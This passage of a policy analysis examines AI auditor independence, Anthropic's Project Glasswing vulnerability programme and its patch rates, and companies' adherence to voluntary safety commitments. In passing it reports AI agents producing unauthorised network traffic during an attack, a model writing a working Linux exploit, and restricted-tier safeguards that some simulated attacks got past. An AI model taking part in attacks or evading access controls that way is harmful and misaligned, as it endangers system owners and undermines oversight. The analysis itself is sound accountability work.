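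Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that all participating developers pay into a common fund, which an independent body would use to pay the evaluators. A contract would let an outsider stop certain steps, such as training with more than a set amount of computing power or releasing a model above a set level of ability. They point to a precedent from before the United States had a central bank, when New York's banks let their clearing house examine them and expel those that failed.

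The proposal is untested in AI, and regulators with strong powers may not use them. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that the Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the assessor | The company, if it wants one | The company, from the register | The developer | Presumably the developer |
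| Who pays | The company, whatever the result | The company | The developer | The plan includes no independent funding |
| Who can dismiss it | The company; the state can end its recognition | The company; the state can strike it off | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer |
| What it may see | Whatever the company agrees to show | The same, but it must list the gaps | What accepted auditing practice requires | As much as an employee |
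| What becomes public | The assessor's methods, not necessarily its findings | Details of the auditor, not necessarily its report | At least a summary of the report | Depends on the contract |
| Can it stop a release? | No | No | No | No |
| Position in late 2026 | Signed; criteria due by 2028 | Signed; register due by 2029 | Signed; audits due from 2028 | Promised in September, still a plan in October |

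None of the three laws could have produced an audit by December 2026, because the first of their duties begin in 2027. The evaluators did not need legislation, so Anthropic and OpenAI have less excuse for delay.

### When the assessor depends on the firm

Under every arrangement in the table, the developer can choose its assessor. An assessor can come to depend on a developer's free help as well as its fees. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face incident in 2026. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that the work used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI had provided free. METR also relied on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. METR might have struggled to do the work if OpenAI had refused to help, though this does not show that it went easy on OpenAI.

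The best evidence on the effects of auditors' dependence on the firms they audit comes from factories. The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to commission a yearly pollution audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of an alternative, run with the state's pollution regulator and covering 473 plants. About half the plants, picked at random, moved to the new system, and the others continued as before.

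Under the new system, plants no longer chose their auditors. Auditors were assigned to plants at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at some of the plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference did not come simply from finding more honest people.

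Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The drop in pollution is perhaps the most important result, because better reports would have done little good if plants had kept polluting as much as before.

An invented example shows why the changes would work. Suppose an auditor would lose $5 million in future fees if it gave a client a bad report, and $20 million if the state caught it lying and struck it off. If the chance of being caught is 10%, lying has an expected cost of $2 million but protects $5 million, so it is profitable. With these sums, the chance would have to exceed 25% to make lying unprofitable. Random assignment removes the $5 million incentive, because the client can no longer reward the auditor by keeping it, and repeated measurements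 raise the chance of being caught.

The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment does not show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. It is still strong evidence against laws that rely on an auditor's professional standards while letting the client hire the auditor.

### Independence without enough power

The history of Meta's Oversight Board suggests that secure funding would not be enough by itself. The company, then called Facebook, created the board to review its decisions about what people may post, and funded it through a separate trust so that the company could not simply stop the money after an unwelcome ruling. In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) draws on her experience as a board member to assess what effective oversight of AI would require.

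Meta agreed to be bound by its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, but not by its advice on general policy. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised how the company had done this, but could not reverse the change. An AI evaluator with secure funding could end up in the same position, able to make a developer fix a particular flaw but only to advise on whether to release the model.

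The comparison has limits. The board mostly judges posts that anyone can read, often after they have spread, and a wrongly deleted post can be restored. An AI evaluator would have to examine secret systems and raise objections before release, so it needs more access than the board has, and objections that the company may ignore are less useful than they are in the board's case.

BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) distinguishes review from accountability, which these schemes tend to blur. In a review, a company and an outsider exchange information and learn about the risks. Accountability usually also requires standards, openness, independent evaluation and a way to judge whether the company's conduct matches its commitments. The article is about the June executive order, but the distinction applies equally to embedded evaluators. They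 would be conducting a review unless someone also decided what counts as failure and what the consequences would be.

BBB National Programs runs self-regulation schemes for American industries and favours independent self-regulation for AI too. However, this approach does less well on the organisation's own test than the organisation suggests. An industry body can write standards and publish results, but a developer that dislikes the results can leave the scheme unless a law or its customers make it stay.

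### How much carries over to AI

The Gujarat auditors were measuring something definite, so an engineer who doubted a reading could return to the same chimney with the same kind of instrument. The result of an AI test depends much more on the testers' time and tools, so repeating the test would not reliably show which assessor had been careless or dishonest. Paying assessors for agreement might lead them all to use the same inadequate method.

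Much of an auditor's work is checking definite facts, such as whether a developer ran the tests its framework required, whether the monitoring software was switched on, and whether a manager overruled a written warning. A second auditor should get the same answers from the same logs. Repeated checks could start with these facts while assessors still disagree about how to measure a model's most dangerous abilities.

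Random assignment would also be harder than in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and many firms able to test a chimney. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and few outsiders can examine them well. Many of those outsiders will have worked for a developer or hold shares in one. Ball suggests making them sell the shares, or limiting the proportion of an assessor's staff who come from the industry. Each new team with an employee's access is also another way someone could steal a model, which is a reason to change assessors every few years instead of every few months.

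Timing also matters more for AI audits. A factory owner who learns in March that the smoke is too dirty can clean it by June, and the harm from the earlier smoke is usually limited, but an AI audit that comes after a release may be too late. Even full access doesn't guarantee speed. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. They want developers to publish how long each model took to build and how long outsiders took to check it, and to state in advance which checks must finish before the next step.

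Governments can change how auditors are paid without waiting for better tests. Illinois already requires audits, so before they begin in January 2028, its legislature could have the state assign auditors from an approved list and collect the fee from developers.

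## Whether restricted access protects people in time, and whom

An assessor can check a developer's safeguards, but much of the protection in a restricted-access programme depends on what the partners do with their early access. Project Glasswing is based on the assumption that defenders who get a powerful model first can repair their software before attackers have anything comparable. During this head start, somebody has to find each flaw, somebody has to write a patch, and the people who run the software have to install it.

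### What Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic reported that by 22 May 2026, six weeks after the launch, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. (Serious means high or critical, the top two of four severity grades.) Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

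Its figures for open-source software are more detailed. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They found that 1,587 were real and 1,094, or 62.4% of those checked, were also serious. If the same share of the unchecked flaws are real and serious, the scan found nearly 3,900 such flaws in total. That estimate would be too high if the reviewers began with the most convincing cases.

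Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had disclosed (14%), and 97 of the 1,596 it had disclosed across all severities (6%). Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, explained to a security mailing list that "disclosed" in these figures means Anthropic had told the maintainers. The public did not yet know the details.

In May, Anthropic reasonably expected many more patches soon, because most of the reports were still within their 90-day disclosure period. It also reasonably thought it was missing some repairs that maintainers had made without announcing them. The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 November shows what happened over the following months.

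| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but unpatched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of unpatched flaws tripled even though the patched share doubled. Maintainers patched 532 flaws between the two dates, or about 23 a week, while the number reported to them grew by about 149 a week. The disclosure period no longer explains the gap between reported and patched flaws. Even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would still have been unpatched more than five months later, unless Anthropic has since removed many of them from its count.

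Results for the partners' own software came in October. The partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, and Anthropic's scanning of open-source code had added 5,500. More than 33,000 of these were serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that the partner data came from only 33 organisations and that developers had so far released more than 9,300 patches. That equals about 7% of the number of flaws, although one patch can fix several. Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times higher because most partners are missing from the data. It may be right, but the partners that supplied figures could be those that found the most flaws.

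Twelve percent of reported flaws have been fixed, which is low, but this is a fairer figure than the one some critics use. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, and Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) divides that by all 37,966 findings to get about half a percent. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, and its analyst has followed the programme closely since April, but this comparison is too harsh because most of the 37,966 are candidates that no person has checked. The ledger also leaves out details until the disclosure period ends, which probably explains why it shows fewer fixes than the 629 on the dashboard.

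VulnCheck also reads a jump in duplicates, from 2 in September to 1,670 in November, as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as two of Anthropic's own findings that turn out to be the same bug. Flaws that were already known fall under "withdrawn", which has only 419 entries. The duplicates are still a nuisance, since Anthropic had already sent many of them to maintainers.

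### The patching rate the head start required

Maintainers had patched 75 of the roughly 3,900 serious flaws that Anthropic projected in May. How fast they needed to patch the rest depends on when attackers would get a comparable model.

On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. On that estimate, the head start would end between December 2026 and June 2027.

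The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download, run and modify. The open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well in cyber tests as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025 the lag was 6 to 10 months. If the shorter lag also held for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, an open-weight equivalent would have been due between August and November 2026.

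| Basis for the estimate | Head start ends | Weeks from 22 May | Serious flaws to patch each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight lag of 4 months | 7 August 2026 | 11 | 345 |
| Open-weight lag of 7 months | 7 November 2026 | 24 | 157 |
| Anthropic's estimate, 6 months | 2 December 2026 | 28 | 137 |
| Anthropic's estimate, 12 months | 2 June 2027 | 54 | 71 |

Maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week, counting all severities. The lowest target in the table is three times that rate, and the highest is fifteen times. The number of possible flaws also rose by 65% between May and November, which raised the target. None of the target rates leaves users time to install the last patches.

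The programme can still be useful despite missing its target, because some serious flaws are much easier to exploit than others. Maintainers who start with the worst can remove much of the danger with a small share of the patches. But the figures rule out the more ambitious hope that volunteers would clear the known flaws in open-source software before attackers could find them too.

### How soon others had a comparable model

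On 30 April, 23 days after the launch of Glasswing, Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already on general sale and that AISI had found it comparable to Mythos at finding security flaws. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos, to complete a simulated attack on a company's network from start to finish. The simulated network had no active defences, so the test is weak evidence of how either model would perform against a well-guarded one.

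When Anthropic gave its 6-to-12-month estimate in June, at least one other company already had a model of similar ability. The estimate could still be right, because it was about many companies and about models released without adequate safeguards. GPT-5.5 ran on OpenAI's servers, where the company could refuse requests and close accounts. An attacker might get around those controls, but that is harder than using a model without any.

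AISI's explanation for why other models catch up so quickly is a bigger problem for restricted access. The institute thinks cyber ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomous work. If so, a company cannot keep the ability scarce for long by withholding one model, because its rivals will reach the same level while trying to build better coding assistants.

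Open-weight models matter more for the length of defenders' head start, because nobody can cut off a user's access. The Decoder reports that they are also much cheaper to run, and that UK AISI warned that defenders would have less time to prepare. The strongest evidence from the summer concerns Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July and planned to make available for download by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it well below the newest frontier models. According to The Decoder, it was still the best open-weight model so far on offensive cyber tasks, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with exploits or attacks.

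That result is somewhat reassuring, but the institutes compared Kimi K3 with the best models of July. Those models were probably stronger than Mythos Preview had been in April, so the gap does not measure how far Kimi K3 was behind Mythos Preview. The head start over people who use open-weight models would have been almost over by early November based on AISI's measured lag, but it had at least another month based on Anthropic's estimate.

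### Found, fixed and installed

A patch protects only the people who install it. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once maintainers have released a fix, and warns that this does not mean users have widely installed it.

Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes how an Anthropic researcher reported a bug that had been in Linux, the operating system on many of the world's servers, since version 4.4. Claude wrote a working attack that took full control of some servers over the internet without a password. The main Linux developers released a fix in mid-October that changed four lines of code.

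On 31 October, two widely used versions of Linux, Ubuntu and Red Hat's, were still vulnerable, and patches were in progress. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million servers that accepted the type of connection the attack uses. He also saw scans that appeared to be looking for the flaw. Nobody had yet seen mass attacks, but attackers can study a published patch to locate the flaw it fixes. The weeks between a patch's release and its installation can therefore be more dangerous than the years before anyone knew of the flaw.

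The losses at each step compound. If 60% of the affected machines had installed the patches available in November, and all the reported flaws were equally dangerous, the programme would have removed 12% × 60%, or about 7%, of the danger from those flaws. The 60% is invented because nobody has published the real figure, which probably varies widely. A patch for a browser that updates itself may reach most users within days, while a hospital may wait months for a chance to restart an old machine.

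Repairs go faster when one organisation controls all the steps. A cloud company that finds a flaw in its own servers can patch them itself, and its customers do not have to do anything. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to these companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. On this evidence, it looks sensible that Glasswing's first partners were large software companies.

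Those customers were using Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, so much of the repair work did not require a restricted model.

### The burden on maintainers

Anthropic ran short of the skilled people needed to check reports. By 2 November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws, about one in six. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* had estimated that sending the original 23,019 to maintainers would take about 2.4 years at the pace of the first two months. Garrity accepted that many would turn out not to be real, so this is an upper estimate.

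Anthropic responded by passing some of the checking to willing maintainers. In October it launched a tool that lets them request a scan and sort the results themselves. Poireault reports that Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. A good engineer may choose to get unchecked reports now rather than wait until next year for checked ones.

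Unchecked reports can be very unreliable, though. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had reviewed by 6 November, 19 were not security flaws, 6 were minor, and 9 were still undecided. Outside firms, by contrast, had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. One project proves little about the others, and Anthropic's percentage includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer will never fix. Still, if even a quarter of unchecked reports are false, maintainers lose time they could have spent on patches, and the patching rate was already the programme's weakest point.

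### Unauthorised access

The head start also depends on keeping people outside the programme from using the model. In April, within weeks of the launch, there were reports of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview. Such access is less damaging than theft of the model, because the developer can shut out an intruder once it notices one. But a skilled attacker who used the model for a day could develop working exploits and keep them after losing access. The head start over that attacker would have lasted only weeks, whatever other companies were doing.

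### The missing comparison

Nobody knows how many attacks would have happened without Glasswing. VulnCheck has traced 442 publicly registered flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. It concludes that the company exaggerated the danger. That figure could also mean that the patches came in time, that the flaws were never attractive to criminals, or that some attacks have gone unnoticed.

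Some of the repairs would have happened anyway. Garrity found several entries in the ledger where the patch appeared to predate Anthropic's report. In one case, another group, AISLE, had found a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. Crediting the programme with every patch in the ledger would overstate its effect. The ledger also leaves out any repairs that resulted from the publicity, which Anthropic says led many other organisations to scan their own code with ordinary models.

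Patching a flaw prevents an attack only if the attacker would have found that flaw and has no other way in. In October, six months after the Linux Foundation joined Glasswing, OpenAI ran an unreleased cyber model on the core of Linux for ten days. Hackaday reports that it produced 948 working exploits that turn limited access to a computer into full control, at a cost of about $1.2 million. If a system still has hundreds of usable flaws, an attacker who loses one can use another. But Anthropic's many duplicate findings may mean that its models tend to find the same bugs. Defenders would then have already fixed many of the flaws that an attacker with a similar model would find, so each repair would be more likely to prevent an attack.

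A better comparison would be between the first 50 organisations and those that joined in June, two months later. Fewer break-ins at the first group during those two months would be weak evidence in the programme's favour, because Anthropic picked that group for its importance and important companies attract more attacks. In later rounds, Anthropic could admit equally qualified applicants in random order, as the researchers in Gujarat did with polluting factories, and compare those who got the model early with those who waited.

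### Schneier's complaint

The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts the claims about both the model and the programme. In *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2026) pointed to AISI's results and to an analysis suggesting that a smaller, cheaper model does just as well with more guidance from its user. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the programme "a fantastic PR move". He found it strange that the May data showed so many flaws and so few patches, but his main objection was that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it.

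Anthropic replies that it cannot describe an unpatched flaw without putting the software's users at risk, and it has promised much more detail once the patches are in wide use. This is plainly right for individual flaws, especially since repairs are slow. One of Schneier's readers noticed that if outsiders lack the data to confirm that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, they also lack the data to deny it, as Schneier did.

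The ledger provides a partial answer, because its 7,349 hashes let anyone check a finding, once Anthropic publishes it, against what the company originally recorded. But a hash cannot show that the flaw was serious, and Garrity complained that Anthropic published severity grades without the measurements behind them. In June he also counted ten findings that were still undisclosed after the 90-day limit.

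Schneier's objection applies most strongly to the partners' results. The ledger covers only open-source software, so readers have only the partners' and Anthropic's word for the 129,000 flaws in the October survey. Anthropic could publish how long the partners took to patch and how many of their patches customers had installed, since neither number would help an attacker. An outside assessor could also check a random sample of the findings in confidence.

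### Who is left out

The partners Anthropic named at the launch were mostly large American companies. The June expansion to more than 15 countries probably still left most countries without a partner. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the new members, which included government organisations, so outsiders cannot tell exactly which countries and industries are missing.

A village clinic outside the programme can still benefit by installing the patches, but it also needs to hear about urgent dangers. Before Anthropic loosened its confidentiality terms in May, Congressman Josh Gottheimer wrote to the company that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others. Quartz (2026) reported that critics feared the restrictions would put smaller organisations at a disadvantage. The looser terms dealt with the legal obstacle to warning others, but partners still have no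 duty to do so.

The programme also does nothing for software used only by those excluded from it. A tax system written for one government, or a program that runs the pumps in one city, will not be on an American company's list of code to scan. Its owner has to find the flaws without the programme's help, and an attacker with a comparable model can look for them too.

In October Anthropic opened its programme much more widely. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) lists small security firms, open-source maintainers and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws among the eligible applicants for the lowest tier. People who are not in any tier can still use the public models to look for flaws in source code they own.

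In one test, Claude Opus 5.5 attempted ten simulated attacks, five times each. The public safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Four attempts succeeded at the lowest access tier, and 34 at the middle tier. Because the test measured attacks, it exaggerates what someone who only wants to repair code would lose from having less access. But for a firm that tests its clients' defences by attacking them, the tier could determine whether the model is useful at all.

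#### Sovereignty

Digital sovereignty is a country's ability to control the digital systems it depends on. *The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty* (Jili, 2026) argues that models such as Mythos raise questions about institutional capacity as well as access to frontier AI. Problems of capacity and problems of access call for different remedies.

Part of the problem with restricted access is who controls it. An electricity company outside the United States that wants the least restricted access to test its grid must apply to an American company, which reviews the application with the American government. It could later lose that access through no fault of its own, as customers did when the US government suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. A government concerned about sovereignty might reasonably prefer a weaker open-weight model that nobody can switch off, even though the spread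 of such a model also helps attackers.

Even if Anthropic admitted every country, a shortage of skilled staff would remain a problem. A ministry with three security engineers could receive a list of 2,000 possible flaws and be no safer, much as curl's maintainer gained little from most of the reports he received. The ministry would need people to check the list, write patches and restart the machines. Countries that lack such people may benefit more from a security company's finished repairs than from direct access to the model, but they would then depend on that company as well.

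#### The partners' commercial advantage

CyberScoop noted that the first partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which compete with other firms to sell security products. Early access let them repair their products before rivals could repair theirs, and learn how to work with the model. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release. Such a company can also tell customers that it uses a model its competitors cannot get. How much business any partner has won this way is unknown.

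Some of the advantage reaches organizations that aren't partners. Cisco published the specification for its evaluation system so that others could build one, and Anthropic offers the partners' tools to other security teams on request. But later arrangements could strengthen the advantage, because Anthropic now lets selected security firms run Mythos 5 inside products they sell. By choosing these firms, the developer also chooses who can compete in part of the security market.

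IBM and Red Hat have done something similar without Anthropic. Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that they found and fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries. Their customers received patches fitted to the older versions they were running, while everyone else had to wait for the public release. Selling faster support is a long-standing and ordinary practice, but it means that those who can pay get patches first.

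#### What wider access would cost

The reply to all these complaints is that each new partner gives attackers another way to reach the model. If each partner independently had a 0.5% chance per year of letting an outsider use the model, the chance of at least one breach in a year would be about 22% with 50 partners (1 − 0.995⁵⁰) and about 63% with 200. Anyone running a programme for the hundreds of thousands of defenders who Anthropic thinks need such tools would have to assume that attackers were among its users from the first day.

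This is a good argument for restricting a dangerous model while its abilities are rare, but it weakens quickly once others have something similar. A comparable model was on general sale by 30 April. With each month after that, the defenders Anthropic turned away lost a little more, and refusing them did a little less to keep such abilities from attackers. On that view, letting smaller firms and individual researchers apply for Mythos models in October, six months after the launch, was reasonable and perhaps late.

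The number of people the programme protects depends more on how many flaws get checked and patched than on how many partners it has. Anthropic already had thousands of open-source flaws waiting to be checked or patched, so adding another hundred organisations to look for more would help mainly in software that nobody has scanned yet. Anthropic's launch credits for running the model were worth up to 25 times its cash donations to open-source security. By November, maintainers still had more than 4,400 reported flaws to patch, and paying them to do this work would have benefited people in every country that uses their software.

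## Whether companies keep voluntary commitments when they become costly

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, when no competitor sold a comparable model. Withholding a model is harder once a rival has a similar one, because customers can buy from the rival and the delay does little to protect the public. Voluntary commitments matter most in that situation, because a company that benefits from waiting has reason to wait even without a commitment.

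### The incentive to release

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a new model that isn't yet safe and must choose whether to hold it back or release it. The table shows their earnings in units of $100 million, with A's first. The numbers come from the harder case in the earlier example of two rival developers.

| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A releases | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

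Suppose two companies, A and B, must each choose whether to release or wait. If B waits, A earns 4 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If B releases, A earns 2 by releasing and 1 by waiting. A therefore does better by releasing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both release and earn 2, although each would have earned 3 if both had waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* applies the term to competition between AI companies.

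As before, a certain penalty above 1 for releasing early makes waiting the better choice, whatever the rival does. If the penalty is 1.5, releasing alone earns 2.5, which is less than the 3 from waiting, and releasing alongside the rival earns 0.5, which is less than the 1 from waiting. Both companies then wait, avoid the penalty and earn 3 instead of 2. A developer may therefore sincerely ask for a rule that it would not follow on its own.

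An uncertain penalty has to be larger. If a company has only a one-in-four chance of incurring the penalty, it must exceed 4. The penalty also has to apply to both companies. If only A faces the penalty of 1.5, A waits, B releases, and A earns 1, which is less than it would earn with no penalty. A company that makes a strict promise alone is in A's position.

Two companies that face the same choice every year might keep a commitment to hold back without a penalty. Each could hold back until the other releases, then release every year after that. A company that breaks the commitment gains 1 this year and loses 1 in every later year, so it should hold back if it values earnings next year more than half as much as the same earnings this year. But this works only if each company can see what the other is doing. It also fails if a single early release wins the market for good, because the company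 that released then faces no later losses.

### The White House pledges of 2023

Fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how far the sixteen had kept them. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company offers rewards to outsiders who report flaws. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. The team accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

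| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 16 companies | 53% |
| Six members of the Frontier Model Forum | 74% |
| Ten other companies | 41% |
| Seven that signed in July 2023 | 69% |
| Eight that signed in September 2023 | 45% |

OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy a model. They averaged 17% there, and eleven scored zero. The average score for rewarding outsiders who report problems was 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

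By contrast, every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to promote them. Fourteen of the sixteen received full scores for marking AI-generated sound and images, although many of those fourteen produced neither. Companies seem to have kept the easier promises more often than the harder ones, but the study did not measure how difficult each promise was to keep, so this is only a rough pattern.

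A low score also doesn't prove that a company broke its word. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company with excellent security might withhold details that could help thieves. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that for each security measure, at least one company had published evidence, so the others could probably say more than they did. Some promises were also too vague to break. Companies promised to protect children, for instance, without saying what that would involve.

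A high score does not show that the pledge changed anything. The researchers think the first companies to sign probably scored better because their business already fitted the commitments. The White House pledges are also a weak test of whether companies keep costly commitments, because none required a company to withhold a model it wanted to sell.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies made a much more demanding promise in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul organised by the British and South Korean governments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework and set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds, according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

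The companies had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. That month The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of them, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, four more companies joined after Seoul, bringing the total to twenty.

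By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Some of these companies may have thought they no longer built frontier models. Still, eight of the twenty had not fully met the commitment to publish a policy, even though writing one costs far less than delaying a product.

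### What the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

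The standard was deliberately high for such a young field, so the low scores alone are not surprising. But a company that copied the best provision on each point from its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median. The immaturity of the science can't explain that gap, because companies in the industry had already written all of those provisions.

Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to proceed with a model. They were much vaguer about when they would stop. Most wrote that they "may consider" a pause or would act "as appropriate", and no company scored above 25% for stating, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk it would accept. Vague wording can be sensible when nobody knows which safeguards will work, but it also lets a company go ahead under pressure without breaking its framework.

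Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies wrote, not what they did, so a careful company with a thin document would score badly. They also work for SaferAI, a non-profit that helped write the framework of G42, which came third. They disclose this and publish their reasoning for every score, so readers can check whether they were generous to G42.

Two companies revised their frameworks during the assessment, and both weakened them in places without a clear explanation. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind removed some numerical benchmarks and added a provision that lets it justify a release by comparing the extra risk with the risk competitors' models already pose.

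xAI's thresholds are perhaps the most troubling example. Its February draft contained specific limits on dangerous abilities. The company released a model called Grok 4 in July, without the documentation its framework had led people to expect, and the model's results in cyber tests exceeded the draft limits. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained those limits. A draft is not yet a promise, and the company may have had good technical reasons for the change. But an outsider could not tell those reasons from a wish to avoid the consequences.

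### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Wildeford recounts that Google announced in 2018, after staff protests, that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. In early 2025, Google removed that commitment, citing competition and a complex geopolitical situation.

Anthropic's case is more important for frontier AI because its Responsible Scaling Policy was the first framework of its kind and other developers imitated it. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the older policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each one required. If its models outgrew its safeguards, Anthropic was to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

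Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, the company no longer has a duty to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The policy now includes regular risk reports, reviews by outsiders and a separate appendix on commitments related to competitors.

In a statement reported by Firstpost, Anthropic gave "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as its two main reasons. One executive had also said that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years, and wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

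The reasoning about competitors follows from the two-company example. If B will release its model anyway, A loses by waiting, and the public faces much the same danger from B's model. A pledge to wait whatever competitors did would have been hard to believe, because Anthropic would have had a strong reason to break it as soon as it mattered.

The blogger thezvi argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments". In his view, the company now decides whether a release's benefits exceed its risks using arguments that it finds reasonable itself. He credits the old policy with achievements including stronger safeguards at Anthropic and the spread of similar frameworks to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but notes that the company had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. His objection is strong because the old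 pledge applied even when rivals pressed ahead. That was what made it valuable, since a company far in front can usually wait without losing its lead, even if it has made no promise.

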